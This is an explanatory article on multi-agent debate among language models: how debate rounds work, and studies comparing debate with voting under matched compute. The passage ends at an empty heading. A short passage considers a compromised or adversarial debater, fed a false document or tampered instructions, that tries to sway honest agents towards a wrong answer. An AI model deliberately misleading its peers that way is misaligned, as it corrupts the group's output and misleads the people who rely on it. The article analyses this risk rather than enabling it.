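# Multi-agent debate among language models: reasoning quality, error propagation and manipulation

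## What multi-agent debate is and how a round works

In multi-agent debate, several language models, or several copies of one model, answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. A vote or some other rule then turns the final answers into one. Researchers introduced the method in 2023 to improve a model's reasoning and reduce invented facts without retraining it. It takes more computation than asking once, since every participant has to write, read and write again. It also exposes each participant to the others' mistakes. Some researchers therefore ask whether debate improves reasoning more than using the same amount of computation without any exchange. Others ask how errors spread through the group and how far one participant can sway the rest.

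### Agents, samples and votes

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. Always picking the most probable token (greedy decoding) gives much the same answer each time the question is asked. Drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities gives answers that differ from run to run, which is why three copies of one model can disagree about a sum. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers differ. A temperature of zero is equivalent to greedy decoding, and higher values make the software pick unlikely tokens more often.

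In general usage, an agent is something that acts, observes the effect and adapts. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that builds its prompts, processes its output and tracks its state. Debate needs something simpler, and an agent here is one running instance of a language model with its own instructions and conversation history. The same model can serve as three agents if each has a separate transcript. In the founding experiments, agents could only write text.

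Models do better on multi-step problems when the prompt gets them to write out the intermediate steps before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many chains of thought from one model at a temperature above zero and kept only the most frequent final answer, a method they called self-consistency. If m samples end in the answers a₁ to aₘ, self-consistency returns the answer a that maximises Σ 1(aᵢ = a), the number of samples that gave that answer. The method assumes that correct chains of thought tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. With 40 samples from PaLM-540B, a Google model, accuracy on GSM8K (a set of grade-school maths word problems) rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs answers that a program can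 compare, such as numbers or letters, and it fails when a mistake is so natural that most samples make it.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the length-adjusted probability that the model had given to the whole solution. This made almost no difference, scoring 74.1% against 74.4% for plain counting. The model rated its right and wrong solutions as about equally likely. Debate assumes that a model can still tell good solutions from bad by reading them side by side, even when its own probabilities don't distinguish them.

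### The procedure

Du, Li and colleagues (2023) established the usual form of the procedure in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Each agent first answers the question alone. The orchestrator, the component that assigns the task and passes messages, then adds the other agents' responses to each agent's conversation and prompts it for an updated answer. This exchange and revision is one debate round. Further rounds repeat it with the updated answers.

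In the code that Du and colleagues released, each agent reads what every other agent wrote in the previous round and then revises its own answer. No agent sees the others' current answers before giving its own. An agent's earlier answer stays in its history alongside the other agents' responses. At the end, for maths and multiple-choice questions, the program returns the most frequent final answer, which amounts to a majority vote when the agents disagree.

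Sources number debate rounds differently. Du and colleagues label the initial answers "Round 1" in their illustrations, and the setting "rounds = 2" in the code produces the initial answers plus one revision. Slides from Du's later talk at ICERM, a mathematics institute at Brown University, start from round 0. Counting the initial answers as round 0 is clearer, and by that count the "two rounds" behind the paper's main results are most likely one debate round.

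In an invented example of a round, three agents have to work out 12 + 15 × 21 + 0 − 3 × 27, an expression of the type that Du and colleagues used. The correct answer is 12 + 315 − 81 = 246. Agent 1 adds 12 and 15 before multiplying, gets 27 × 21 = 567, subtracts 81 and answers 486. Agent 2 answers 246. Agent 3 takes the operations in the right order but miscalculates 15 × 21 as 305, and answers 236. A vote at this point would be a three-way tie. The released code would break it in favour of the agent listed first, so the output would be 486.

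In the first debate round, Agent 1 reads two solutions that both multiply before adding, and sees its mistake. It still has to choose between 315 and 305. If it redoes the multiplication, it finds that 15 × 20 is 300, plus 15 is 315, and answers 246. In the second round, Agent 3 then sees 315 in both of its peers' solutions, checks its own work and corrects its answer. If Agent 1 instead copies Agent 3's working, it answers 236. In the second round, Agent 2, which had been right from the start, then sees that both peers agree on 236 and switches to their answer.

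| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round zero | 486 | 246 | 236 | tie |
| Round one, Agent 1 checks the multiplication | 246 | 246 | 236 | 246 |
| Round two | 246 | 246 | 246 | 246 |
| Round one, Agent 1 copies Agent 3 | 236 | 246 | 236 | 236 |
| Round two | 236 | 236 | 236 | 236 |

A correction is a change from a wrong answer to a right one during debate, and a subversion is a change from right to wrong. In the good run, Agents 1 and 3 make corrections. In the bad run, Agent 2's change is a subversion, and it is also conformity if Agent 2 moved only because two peers held 236, whatever their reasons. Agent 1's change from 486 to 236 is neither a correction nor a subversion, because both answers are wrong, but it leads to the bad outcome. The exchange cleared up Agent 1's confusion about the order of operations in both runs, but in the bad run the same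 message also passed on a multiplication error. Both runs end in unanimity, so an observer can't tell from agreement alone which one took place.

### Design choices

Anyone who sets up a debate has to choose the number of agents, n, and the number of debate rounds, r. In total, the agents write n(r + 1) responses and read n(n − 1)r responses from peers. With three agents and one round, they write six responses and read six. With ten agents and two rounds, they write 30 and read 180, which is why Du and colleagues had a model summarise the peers' responses once the groups grew large.

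The agents can all run the same model (a homogeneous group) or different ones (a heterogeneous group). They can share one set of instructions or have different roles, such as a mathematician and a doctor, or one agent that must defend an answer and another that must attack it. Each agent can read all the others or only some of them. The group's topology is the pattern of which agents read which others. With a sparser topology, agents read less, and both good and bad solutions spread more slowly.

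The final output can come from a vote or from a model. A vote is simple, and no single agent controls it. A model can act as a judge that picks a side or as an aggregator. AgentScope's *Multi-Agent Debate*, a tutorial for a software framework, describes "solvers" that exchange answers and an aggregator that collects and summarises them. An aggregator can handle answers that a program can't tally, such as essays, but the outcome then depends on one more model that can make its own errors.

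### The 2023 experiments

Du and colleagues, at MIT and Google Brain, drew inspiration from Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, which describes a mind as many simple processes, none of them intelligent by itself. They compare debate to a student who solves an exam question by two methods and, if the answers differ, rechecks both until the answers match.

They ran their main experiments on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the March 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT, mostly with three agents. Three of the six tasks test reasoning: evaluating random arithmetic expressions, solving GSM8K math problems, and choosing a good next chess move, which the chess program Stockfish scored. The other three test factual accuracy: writing short biographies of computer scientists, answering MMLU's multiple-choice exam questions across many subjects, and naming a legal move in a given chess position. Most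 tasks used only a hundred questions. The baselines were a single agent, with and without instructions to reflect on its own answer, and, for the reasoning tasks, a majority vote among agents that didn't see each other's answers.

| Task | Single agent | Self-reflection | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (%) | 67.0 | 72.1 | 75.0 | 81.8 |
| GSM8K (%) | 77.0 | 75.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
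| Chess move quality (Stockfish score) | 91.4 | 102.1 | 105.2 | 122.9 |
| Biographies (%) | 66.0 | 68.3 | – | 73.8 |
| MMLU (%) | 63.9 | 57.7 | – | 71.1 |
| Legal chess moves (%) | 29.3 | 38.8 | – | 45.2 |

Debate has the best score in every row. The most important comparison is with the vote, which also gets several tries at the question. The vote figures come from the conference version, Du, Li and colleagues (2024). The 2023 preprint gave the vote 69.0% on arithmetic and 102.2 on chess, so the revision cut debate's lead on arithmetic from 12.8 points to 6.8, while the debate scores did not change. On GSM8K, debate leads by four questions in a hundred, which could easily be due to chance because the standard errors on the two scores are 3.9 and 3.5 points. The comparison also favors debate because three agents who answer and then revise write six responses, while a vote among three agents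 needs only three.

Du and colleagues left the vote out for the factual tasks because, they said, the responses are hard to compare with one another. That is true of biographies, but it is a strange reason for MMLU, where every answer is a letter and the released code picks the debate's final answer by counting how many agents chose each letter.

Some individual debates are more impressive than the averages. Three agents asked to compute 3 + 7 × 9 + 19 − 21 × 18 first answered 378, −351 and −357. All three were wrong, but after one exchange two of them had the right answer, −293, which no vote over the initial answers could have produced. In a small trial that paired two different models on 20 GSM8K problems, Google's Bard solved 11 alone, ChatGPT solved 14 alone, and the two solved 17 in debate.

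The appendix also includes debates in which an agent gave up a correct answer. In one problem, a reported concert audience of 48 overstates the true number by 20%, so the true number is 48 ÷ 1.2 = 40. One agent answered 40, and its peer took 20% off 48 and answered 38.4. In the next round, the first agent said that its peer had misread the percentage and promised to keep to its original method, but then computed 48 × 0.8 = 38.4. Both agents gave 38 as their final answer. In another problem, about toy production, an agent reached the correct answer of 18 after the first exchange, but a round later both agents had settled on 3.6. Du and colleagues acknowledge that debates can converge on a wrong answer, which the agents then confidently affirm.

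They also found the agents "agreeable", and suspected that this came from the training that makes chat models follow instructions and please their users. Prompts that made the agents more stubborn led to longer debates and better final answers. Accuracy on arithmetic rose as they added agents. It also rose with more rounds, up to the fourth by their count, and then levelled off. Giving the agents different personas raised accuracy on MMLU from 71.1% to 74.2%.

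### Debate with assigned sides

Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, built a more combative version at about the same time. They wanted to address a weakness of self-reflection that they call Degeneration-of-Thought. Once a model is confident in an answer, they argue, asking it to reconsider yields no new ideas, even if the answer is wrong. To show this, they made models complete five rounds of either self-reflection or debate and measured how often each round contradicted the one before, which seldom happened under self-reflection.

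Their remedy is a debate in a state of "tit for tat". An affirmative debater gives an answer, and a negative debater has instructions to disagree and give its own reasons and answer. The two speak in a fixed order, so the negative debater reads its opponent's answer before responding, and the group has no second independent answer to use in a vote. After each iteration, a judge, also a language model, decides whether the debate has produced a correct solution and ends it if so. If three iterations pass without one, the judge extracts an answer from the transcript.

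They tested the design on two sets of problems where the first idea that comes to mind is usually wrong. One set has 200 counter-intuitive arithmetic questions. In one example, Alice walks up a hill at 1 metre per second and down at 3, and the task is to find her average speed. If the hill is d metres long, she covers 2d metres in d + d/3 seconds, so the answer is 1.5 metres per second, not the tempting 2. The other set has ambiguous Chinese sentences to translate, including one with a military phrase that literally means "eat up an enemy division". GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the latter both with and without self-reflection, translated the phrase literally, while the debate produced the intended meaning, "eliminate".

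On the arithmetic set, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.0% alone, 27.5% with self-reflection, 29.5% with self-consistency and 37.0% with debate. GPT-4 alone scored 51.0%. Debate generated 2.46 times as many tokens as a single chain-of-thought answer, and self-reflection 1.83 times as many. Debate beat self-consistency by 7.5 points here, compared with its 4-point lead over majority vote on GSM8K in the experiments of Du and colleagues, plausibly because an appointed opponent helps most when the obvious answer is wrong. But the self-consistency baseline may have been weak, since Liang and colleagues report running their experiments at temperature zero. If that setting also applied to self-consistency, its samples were nearly identical and voting could do little to improve the answer.

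It is less clear whether the design cures the fixation. On the translation task, a measure of how much the second answer differs from the first rose from 19.3 under self-reflection to 49.7 under debate, but much of that difference arose because the negative debater was told to disagree. The share of translations that defied common sense fell only from 29.0% to 24.8%. Telling the debaters to dispute every point produced worse translations than a milder instruction did. Going from two debaters to four lowered the human rating from 3.69 to 3.49 on a five-point scale, and forcing the debate to continue after the first iteration also lowered quality. Du and colleagues had found gains from more agents and more rounds on a different task with a different protocol, so neither result establishes a general rule about the size of a debate.

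When GPT-3.5 debated GPT-4 before a GPT-4 judge, the judge sided with the GPT-4 debater 136 times to 52 when it argued the negative side and 120 to 77 when it argued the affirmative. Liang and colleagues interpret this as the judge favouring its own model. They may be right, but GPT-4 was also the better translator in their tests, so a fair judge would also have sided with it more often.

### Two procedures under one name

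Geoffrey Irving and colleagues also used two debaters on opposing sides before a judge in a different proposal, made in 2018 as a way for people to check AI systems. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, separates the two kinds of debate by purpose. In debate for answer generation, agents exchange and revise responses to improve their joint output. In debate for oversight, agents argue to improve the verdict of a judge who could not settle the question unaided.

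These are different claims, and evidence for one does little to support the other. A group of agents might score higher after discussion and still leave an outsider unable to tell when the group is wrong. Two debaters might also show a judge which step is weak without ever changing their own minds. The design of Liang and colleagues belongs with answer generation, although it resembles oversight, because its judge is the same sort of model as the debaters and success is measured by answer quality.

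### The case for debate

Debate is meant to improve answers by filtering out errors. Agents make different mistakes and read each other's working, and a bad step is easier to spot in someone else's solution than in one's own. But if the agents share a mistake, none of them will spot it. If an agent cannot tell a sound step from a plausible one, the bad step spreads as easily as the good one, as it did through Agent 1 in the second run of the arithmetic example. Agents must also be willing to change their answers. On 50 opinion questions, with models from 2026, Qian found that agents ended with the option they had started with in over 90% of comparisons. Opinion questions have no right answer to converge on, so this figure may not carry over to mathematics. For mathematics, Qian summarizes several evaluations as finding that debate has no reliable advantage over a well-prompted single model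 or repeated independent sampling. Later work attributes most of the measured gain from debate to voting rather than discussion.

A second argument is that debate is safer, because a group should be harder to mislead than one agent. If one member has read a false document, or someone has tampered with its instructions, the unaffected members can outvote it or win the argument. Du and colleagues offer some support for this. They found it very difficult to persuade an agent to change an answer that many copies of the model had given independently.

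The outvoting part of that argument works best without any debate. If three agents never communicate, a compromised one controls only its own vote, and two honest agents who both have the right answer will outvote it. If they do communicate, the compromised agent can also try to persuade the other two before they vote. The result then depends on whether the honest agents' arguments are more persuasive. Agent 3 in the example was not compromised, yet its single multiplication error was enough to mislead both of its peers. An adversarial debater, an agent that someone has instructed or altered to push the group towards a wrong answer, would try to mislead them deliberately.

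## How to test whether debate improves reasoning

Debate often outperforms a single answer from the same model, but so does a vote among several independent answers. The improvement from debate may come from the extra attempts, the extra tokens, or the exchange itself, and only an improvement from the exchange supports using debate.

### Splitting the gain

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting on 23 open-weight models with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. Three copies of a model answered each question and then debated for two rounds (three if the initial answers are counted, as in the paper). This produced nine responses, so the control was a majority vote over nine independent answers from the same model. The scores below are averages over the 23 models, with 100 problems per task, and the last two columns are differences between those scores.

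| Task | Single answer (%) | Vote of nine (%) | Debate (%) | Vote minus single | Debate minus vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 90.6 | 91.5 | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 91.0 | 91.2 | +3.1 | +0.2 |
| MMLU | 69.9 | 76.8 | 76.5 | +6.9 | −0.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6 | 80.6 | 78.3 | +8.0 | −2.3 |

On MMLU, debate scored 6.6 points higher than a single answer, but the vote scored 6.9 points higher without any exchange, so comparing debate only with a single answer doesn't show that the exchange helped. Of the four differences between debate and the vote, only the one on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, is too large to attribute to chance, and there debate scored 2.3 points lower than the vote.

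Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, turns this split into a general accounting rule. PACE is short for Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation, a proposed standard for such comparisons. Let B be the budget that a debate used, and let f(B) be the best accuracy that the same model can reach within B if no instance reads another's output. Then:

gain from communication = accuracy of debate − f(B)

gain from extra computation = f(B) − accuracy of one answer

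The two add up to the raw gain. Nobody knows f(B), because the methods it covers include votes of any size, one very long chain of thought, and votes over several long chains. In practice, researchers have to use a baseline that someone has run instead. If that baseline stays within the budget, it can be worse than the best method but not better. So, apart from noise, the measured difference is at least as favourable to debate as the true one.

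Even a positive difference would not prove that the agents had learned from each other's arguments, because debate also gives each agent another attempt at the question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi ran debates among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, and in one condition replaced every peer message with a message about a different question. On 250 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, the agents scored 56.7% with real messages and 55.0% with irrelevant ones, a difference of about four questions.

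### What a debate costs

A fair comparison needs an exchange rate between debates and independent samples. Write K for the number of agents, R for the number of debate rounds, c for the tokens in the prompt and ℓ for the tokens in one response. One independent sample costs c + ℓ tokens. The K(R + 1) responses in a debate, each with its prompt, cost K(R + 1)(c + ℓ), and reading the peers' responses adds R · K(K − 1) · ℓ. Let r be the completion's share of one sample's tokens, ℓ/(c + ℓ). Dividing the total by the cost of one sample then gives the number of samples that cost as much as the debate:

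k = K(R + 1) + R · K(K − 1) · r

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts the initial answers as a round, so the original formula has T in place of R + 1.

If five agents debate for one round, they make 5 × 2 = 10 calls to the model and read 5 × 4 = 20 peer responses. When prompts are as long as responses (r = 0.5), reading each response uses half as many tokens as a sample, so the debate uses as many tokens as 10 + 10 = 20 samples. A vote over ten answers would match the number of calls but use only half the tokens. With three agents and one round, the debate uses as many tokens as 6 + 3 = 9 samples.

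The formula assumes that agents read only their peers' latest messages. If they reread the whole conversation each round, the formula becomes K(R + 1) + ½K²R(R + 1)r, which grows with the square of the number of rounds. Five agents debating for three rounds then use the equivalent of 95 samples instead of 50, again with r = 0.5. Agents in the 23-model study most likely reread older messages too. The study's debates used 3.4 times as many tokens as its nine-answer votes, although both generated about the same amount of text. Reading only the latest messages could have raised the ratio to at most 21/9, or about 2.3.

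PACE measures the budget in six resources: tokens used for hidden reasoning, total tokens, money, time, independent samples, and calls to outside tools. Two systems that use the same amount of one resource seldom use the same amount of the others. Many disagreements about debate arise because experimenters held different resources equal.

### What a baseline can show

When budgets differ, a gain over a baseline can be credited to communication only if the baseline had at least as much of the chosen resource as the debate. A gain can be ruled out if a baseline with no more of that resource than the debate did as well or better. Otherwise, the result leaves the question open.

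Suppose the five-agent debate above, which uses as much compute as 20 samples, scores 80%. If a vote over five samples also scores 80%, the debate has gained nothing from communication, because voting did just as well with less compute. If the vote over five scores 78%, the result is inconclusive, since a vote over 20 might have scored 81%. The debate shows a gain only if it beats a vote over 20 samples, and even then only over voting, because another method without communication might do better still. The comparison with a three-agent vote in Du and colleagues is inconclusive because the vote used less compute than the debate and scored lower.

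The useful baseline that takes the least compute is a vote over the agents' initial answers, which Choi and colleagues used in 2025. It needs no extra calls, since every debate already produces those answers. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's MMLU-Pro experiment, stopping at this vote would have used 78% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, with a margin of error of about four points.

The same experiment compared debate with larger votes. For the same number of tokens, estimated accuracy was 58.1% for voting and 56.7% for debate. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6.5 points in favour of voting to 3.5 in favour of debate, so the result rules out a large benefit from debate but not a small one. The debates ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers. Anyone who takes agreement as a sign of correctness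 would therefore be misled far more often after a debate, even though accuracy is about the same.

### The audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined the results of nine published studies of debate and other multi-agent systems. Some reported both a single greedy answer and a sampled baseline, such as a vote. The multi-agent system beat the greedy answer in 123 of those comparisons, but in 53 of the 123 it did not beat the sampled baseline. By the audit's estimate, only 15 of those 53 leads over the greedy answer were larger than noise. Across all 474 comparisons with a sampled or budget-matched baseline, the multi-agent system failed to beat the baseline in 74% and scored 4.2 points lower on average.

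The figure of 53 out of 123 is less informative about debate than it seems. Changing the baseline from a single answer to a vote doesn't change the multi-agent system's score, so its lead shrinks by exactly as much as voting raises the baseline score. The figure mostly reflects how often that gain was large enough to cancel the lead.

The audit is also a preprint by a single author, who chose five of the nine studies without a search protocol. Six of the nine were themselves sceptical audits, and one paper supplied 180 of the 516 multi-agent configurations. The author extracted the numbers with scripts and checked only a sample. The 74% therefore describes these nine studies, not the whole field. It also covers many systems that don't debate, such as groups where a coordinator hands out subtasks.

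### Results with equal calls or equal thinking

*Should We Be Going MAD?* (Smit and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison that concentrated on medical questions, found that debate did not reliably outperform other ways of combining several answers. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit, debate-based systems beat the sampled baseline in 21% of the study's comparisons and scored 2.1 points lower on average. The audit could not settle 12 of the 28 configurations because the study had not reported enough about the resources each side used. These results are now mainly of historical interest.

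In *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters), giving 36 pairings of benchmark and model. Each method made about six calls per question. The method of Du and colleagues beat a single chain-of-thought answer in five of the 36 pairings, tied in 16 and lost in 15. No other debate method won more often. The method of Liang and colleagues, which uses affirmative and negative debaters, won none and lost 28. Self-consistency did better than chain of thought in most cases where it applied.

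These results look worse for debate than those of Ferreira and colleagues, and the prompts may explain part of the difference. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini scored 65.3% with a plain prompt, 80.7% with an added instruction to think step by step, and 74.7% with Du and colleagues' debate method. Zhang and colleagues kept each debate method's original implementation, so if those prompts drew out less step-by-step work, some of the deficit comes from the prompts rather than from debate. Zhang and colleagues write that Du and colleagues' method did worse than chain of thought on all nine benchmarks with GPT-4o-mini, but their table shows debate ahead on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. On MATH, debate also beat self-consistency, by 75.4% to 74.0%.

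The number of calls is a crude measure of computation for models that reason at length before they answer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) instead fixed the total number of thinking tokens, not counting prompts and final answers. A single agent could use all the tokens on one chain of thought. In the debate condition, two debaters answered independently and then criticised each other, with the tokens split evenly between these steps, and an aggregator gave the final answer. The questions required several linked facts, and the models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

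Debate averaged 37.0% and the single agent 29.0% with 100 thinking tokens, but the single agent led by 39.0% to 38.0% with 500. Tran and Kiela discount the result at 100 tokens because neither system produces useful reasoning with so few. Debate may also have had an advantage because its agents could do some of their reasoning in answers and critiques that did not count towards the budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi puts debate 1.2 to 3.5 points behind a single agent at budgets of 500 tokens and above, though those figures appear to average debate with a second multi-agent design.

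The average at 500 tokens combines opposing results from different models. Debate led on Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four, by 66.0% to 60.0% on one question set and 43.5% to 39.1% on the other, but it trailed on the other three models on both sets. Tran and Kiela have reason to distrust the Gemini figures, because the model's visible reasoning levelled off well below the budget they requested, and several calls together produced more of it than a single call. The budgets may therefore not have been equal on Gemini.

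They also give a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do better. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in the single agent's context, and M the messages that agents pass on. The messages derive from C, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality, I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M), where I measures how much one variable reveals about another. The messages can lose information about the answer that was in C but can't add any. An ideal reasoner with C therefore makes no more errors than an ideal reasoner with M.

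The theorem is true, but it doesn't settle whether debate improves reasoning, because models get maths problems wrong even though the problem contains all the information needed to answer it. Models improve with more computation, and reading a peer's attempt is one way to use it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a similar theorem and notes that it implies nothing about whether debate or self-consistency does better with the same number of tokens. Tran and Kiela themselves predict that several agents can match a single agent when the single agent makes poor use of a long or noisy context.

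### More from the 23-model study

The 23-model study is the most favorable to debate in one respect, because it gave debate and voting the same number of responses and did not count the text agents read from each other. Debate still tied with voting or lost to it. Agents changed wrong answers to correct ones in 7.6% of agent-problem pairs and correct answers to wrong ones in 4.0%, but voting gained as much from its extra samples. In a separate test with ten groups of mixed models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after one debate round and then stayed flat through the fourth. In 80 groups of three different models, debate scored 1.0 point lower than a vote over nine answers from the same three models.

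Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that had made debate look worse than it was. A debate transcript grows with every round, but a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. For five models that reason at length, the transcripts filled the window and left no room for an answer, and the scoring program marked the empty responses as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points before Ferreira and colleagues enlarged the windows and by 0.06 afterwards. Other studies that found debate slightly worse may have had the same undetected problem.

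Ferreira and colleagues found that personas lowered accuracy, whereas Du and colleagues had found that different personas raised it on MMLU. Ferreira's team wrote 50 unconventional reasoning styles, such as a Zen master who speaks in koans. For each model, they measured how far apart the personas lay in the model's internal representations and built eleven teams, ranging from near-duplicates to the most varied. The near-duplicates did worst, scoring 4.3 points lower on GSM8K, 4.2 on MMLU and 7.3 on CommonsenseQA than a debate without personas. More varied teams did about as well as the near-duplicates or slightly better, so the harm came from having a persona at all, not from the differences between personas. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that playing a role takes up capacity that a small model needs for the question, and stronger models did lose less accuracy. The result may not hold for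 ordinary roles, such as a doctor or a mathematician.

### Where debate comes out ahead

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable verdict in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They ran 34 configurations of four methods on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with Llama 3.1 70B. The methods were debate, self-consistency, self-refinement (where a model revises its own draft) and mixture-of-agents. In mixture-of-agents, several instances propose answers, each later layer of instances reads the previous layer's proposals and writes better ones, and one instance writes the final answer after the last layer. Unlike debaters, the instances keep no memory of earlier layers.

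A single chain-of-thought answer scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times as much compute, self-consistency reached 68.7% (ten samples), debate 70.0% (four agents, one debate round) and mixture-of-agents 71.4% (five models, four layers). Self-refinement scored lower than the single answer. Adding agents to a debate improved accuracy up to four agents, while adding rounds made no noticeable difference or lowered it. The paper recommends self-consistency for budgets up to three times the compute of a single answer.

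Debate's lead of 1.3 points is smaller than the uncertainty of about 3 points on each score. Choosing the best of many configurations on the same questions also tends to favor lucky ones. Wunderlich and colleagues reply that similar patterns appear on a second benchmark and with a smaller model. However, in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's test on MMLU-Pro with Llama 3.1 8B, mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below voting at equal tokens.

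The two studies also measured compute differently. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated processing time. A model can read many tokens at once but must write them one at a time, so reading is faster. Their formulas and hardware figures imply that the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 12 times as long to write a token as to read one. By that measure, the five-agent debate in the worked example is equivalent to 11 or 12 samples instead of 20. Someone who pays for processing time can therefore afford more debate than someone who pays the same price for every token.

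*Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) tests an extreme case in which each agent has a fixed window and every token it reads from its peers leaves one fewer for reasoning. With n agents, a window of W tokens, a question of q tokens, peer messages of m tokens each and a small overhead c, each agent has g = W − q − (n − 1)m − c tokens left for reasoning. A self-consistency sample reads no peer messages, so it has W − q − c.

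Suppose the context window is 2,000 tokens, the question takes 200 and each message takes 300, ignoring overhead. An agent in a group of five reads four peers' messages and has 600 tokens left for reasoning, while an independent sample has 1,800. Suppose also that the model's accuracy with unlimited room is 80%, and that it reaches 98% of that level with 1,800 tokens and 90% with 600. The independent sample is then right 78.4% of the time and the debater 72%. For the debater to match the independent sample, the peers' messages would have to raise accuracy with unlimited room from 80% to more than 87%. Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of peer messages on this accuracy and found it small and sometimes negative.

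One study compared debate with self-consistency at 980 combinations of context window and group size, using five open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Self-consistency matched or beat debate in 93% of the combinations. It was significantly better in 57% and debate was significantly better in 0.5%, while the remaining differences were not statistically significant. With windows of 1,200 tokens, the average gap was 42 points, or 13.7 points excluding cases where agents had almost no room left to reason. At 6,000 tokens, the average gap was below one point.

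The results conflict less once we know how each study set its budget. When reading other agents' messages used little or none of the budget, as in the tests by Ferreira, Tran and Wunderlich and their colleagues, debate scored on average within about two points of the method it was compared with, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. When reading used up the budget for reasoning, debate scored much lower. None of these studies shows a large gain from communication when every agent has the same information.

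Tasks that involve tools might be different, because agents can divide the work and bring back new information. *Capable Language Models Can Outgrow the Benefits of Collaboration* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied such tasks with a cap on the number of steps each system could take. According to the summaries by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and by Tran and Kiela, collaboration helped mainly with weaker models or harder tasks, and the benefit levelled off once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. The audit includes 18 of the paper's comparisons, on repairing software and on working at a command line. A group with a central coordinator beat the single agent in five of them and scored 4.2 points lower on average. This is evidence about coordination more than about debate, since a coordinator can hand out work without the agents arguing.

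The matched comparisons of debate and voting described here used small models or models from 2025 or earlier, so they leave open whether debate helps current frontier models. If collaboration matters less as models improve, debate should have little to offer the frontier models of 2026. But there are two hints to the contrary. Debate did best on the strongest model that Tran and Kiela tested. In the 23-model study, the largest model, Llama 4 Scout, scored 87% on MMLU in a debate with varied personas and 83% with matched voting, a result that Ferreira and colleagues dismiss as an anecdote.

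### Whether a right answer shows good reasoning

All these comparisons score only the final answer. An agent can get a four-option question right one time in four by guessing, or copy the answer from a peer without following the argument. A group can therefore score higher without reasoning better.

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) used logic puzzles where guessing rarely works and they could follow each step. Every character is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either. The agents must work out who is who from what the characters say. In an example with four characters and exactly one spy, there are 4 × 2³ = 32 possible assignments, so a blind guess succeeds about 3% of the time.

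Each agent first proposed a full solution. The group then discussed the characters one at a time, and after each discussion every agent could revise its answer for that character. A majority vote then decided each role. The groups mixed models such as GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen Turbo. On puzzles with four characters, the share solved completely rose from 17.3% before the debate to 69.3% after it. With eight characters, it rose from 3.3% to 36.0%.

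These gains, measured against a vote on the initial answers, are by far the largest of any study here. But the comparison does not control for computation. With three agents and four characters, the procedure takes 30 turns, ten per agent, while the initial vote takes three. It also makes every agent consider one character at a time, which could help an agent working alone. When a vote had no clear winner, a supervisor, such as the stronger GPT-5, broke the tie. Under the PACE rule, the result does not establish whether communication helped.

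Records of which agents changed their minds are more informative. When most of the group was right about a character, agents in that majority ended up right over 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, agents in it corrected the error in 34.4% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30.0% with GPT-5 mini. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite mostly stayed with the majority, and in one of its teams it corrected the error in only 3.6% of cases. These corrections were rare, but they were more strongly associated with a correct final solution than any other change Wu and colleagues tracked.

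To test whether agents followed good reasons, Wu and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-R1, rate the soundness of each argument from 1 to 4. Agents that followed highly rated arguments ended up right more than 90% of the time. Those that didn't were right less than 55% of the time, with one model as an exception. Wu and colleagues conclude that rational behaviour drives correction. They may be right, but a judge that can solve the puzzle will tend to give high ratings to arguments for the correct answer, so agents that follow those arguments will tend to be right whether or not they understood them. A stricter test would give agents sound and unsound arguments for the same correct answer and check whether they can tell which are sound.

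## Why voting accounts for most of the gain

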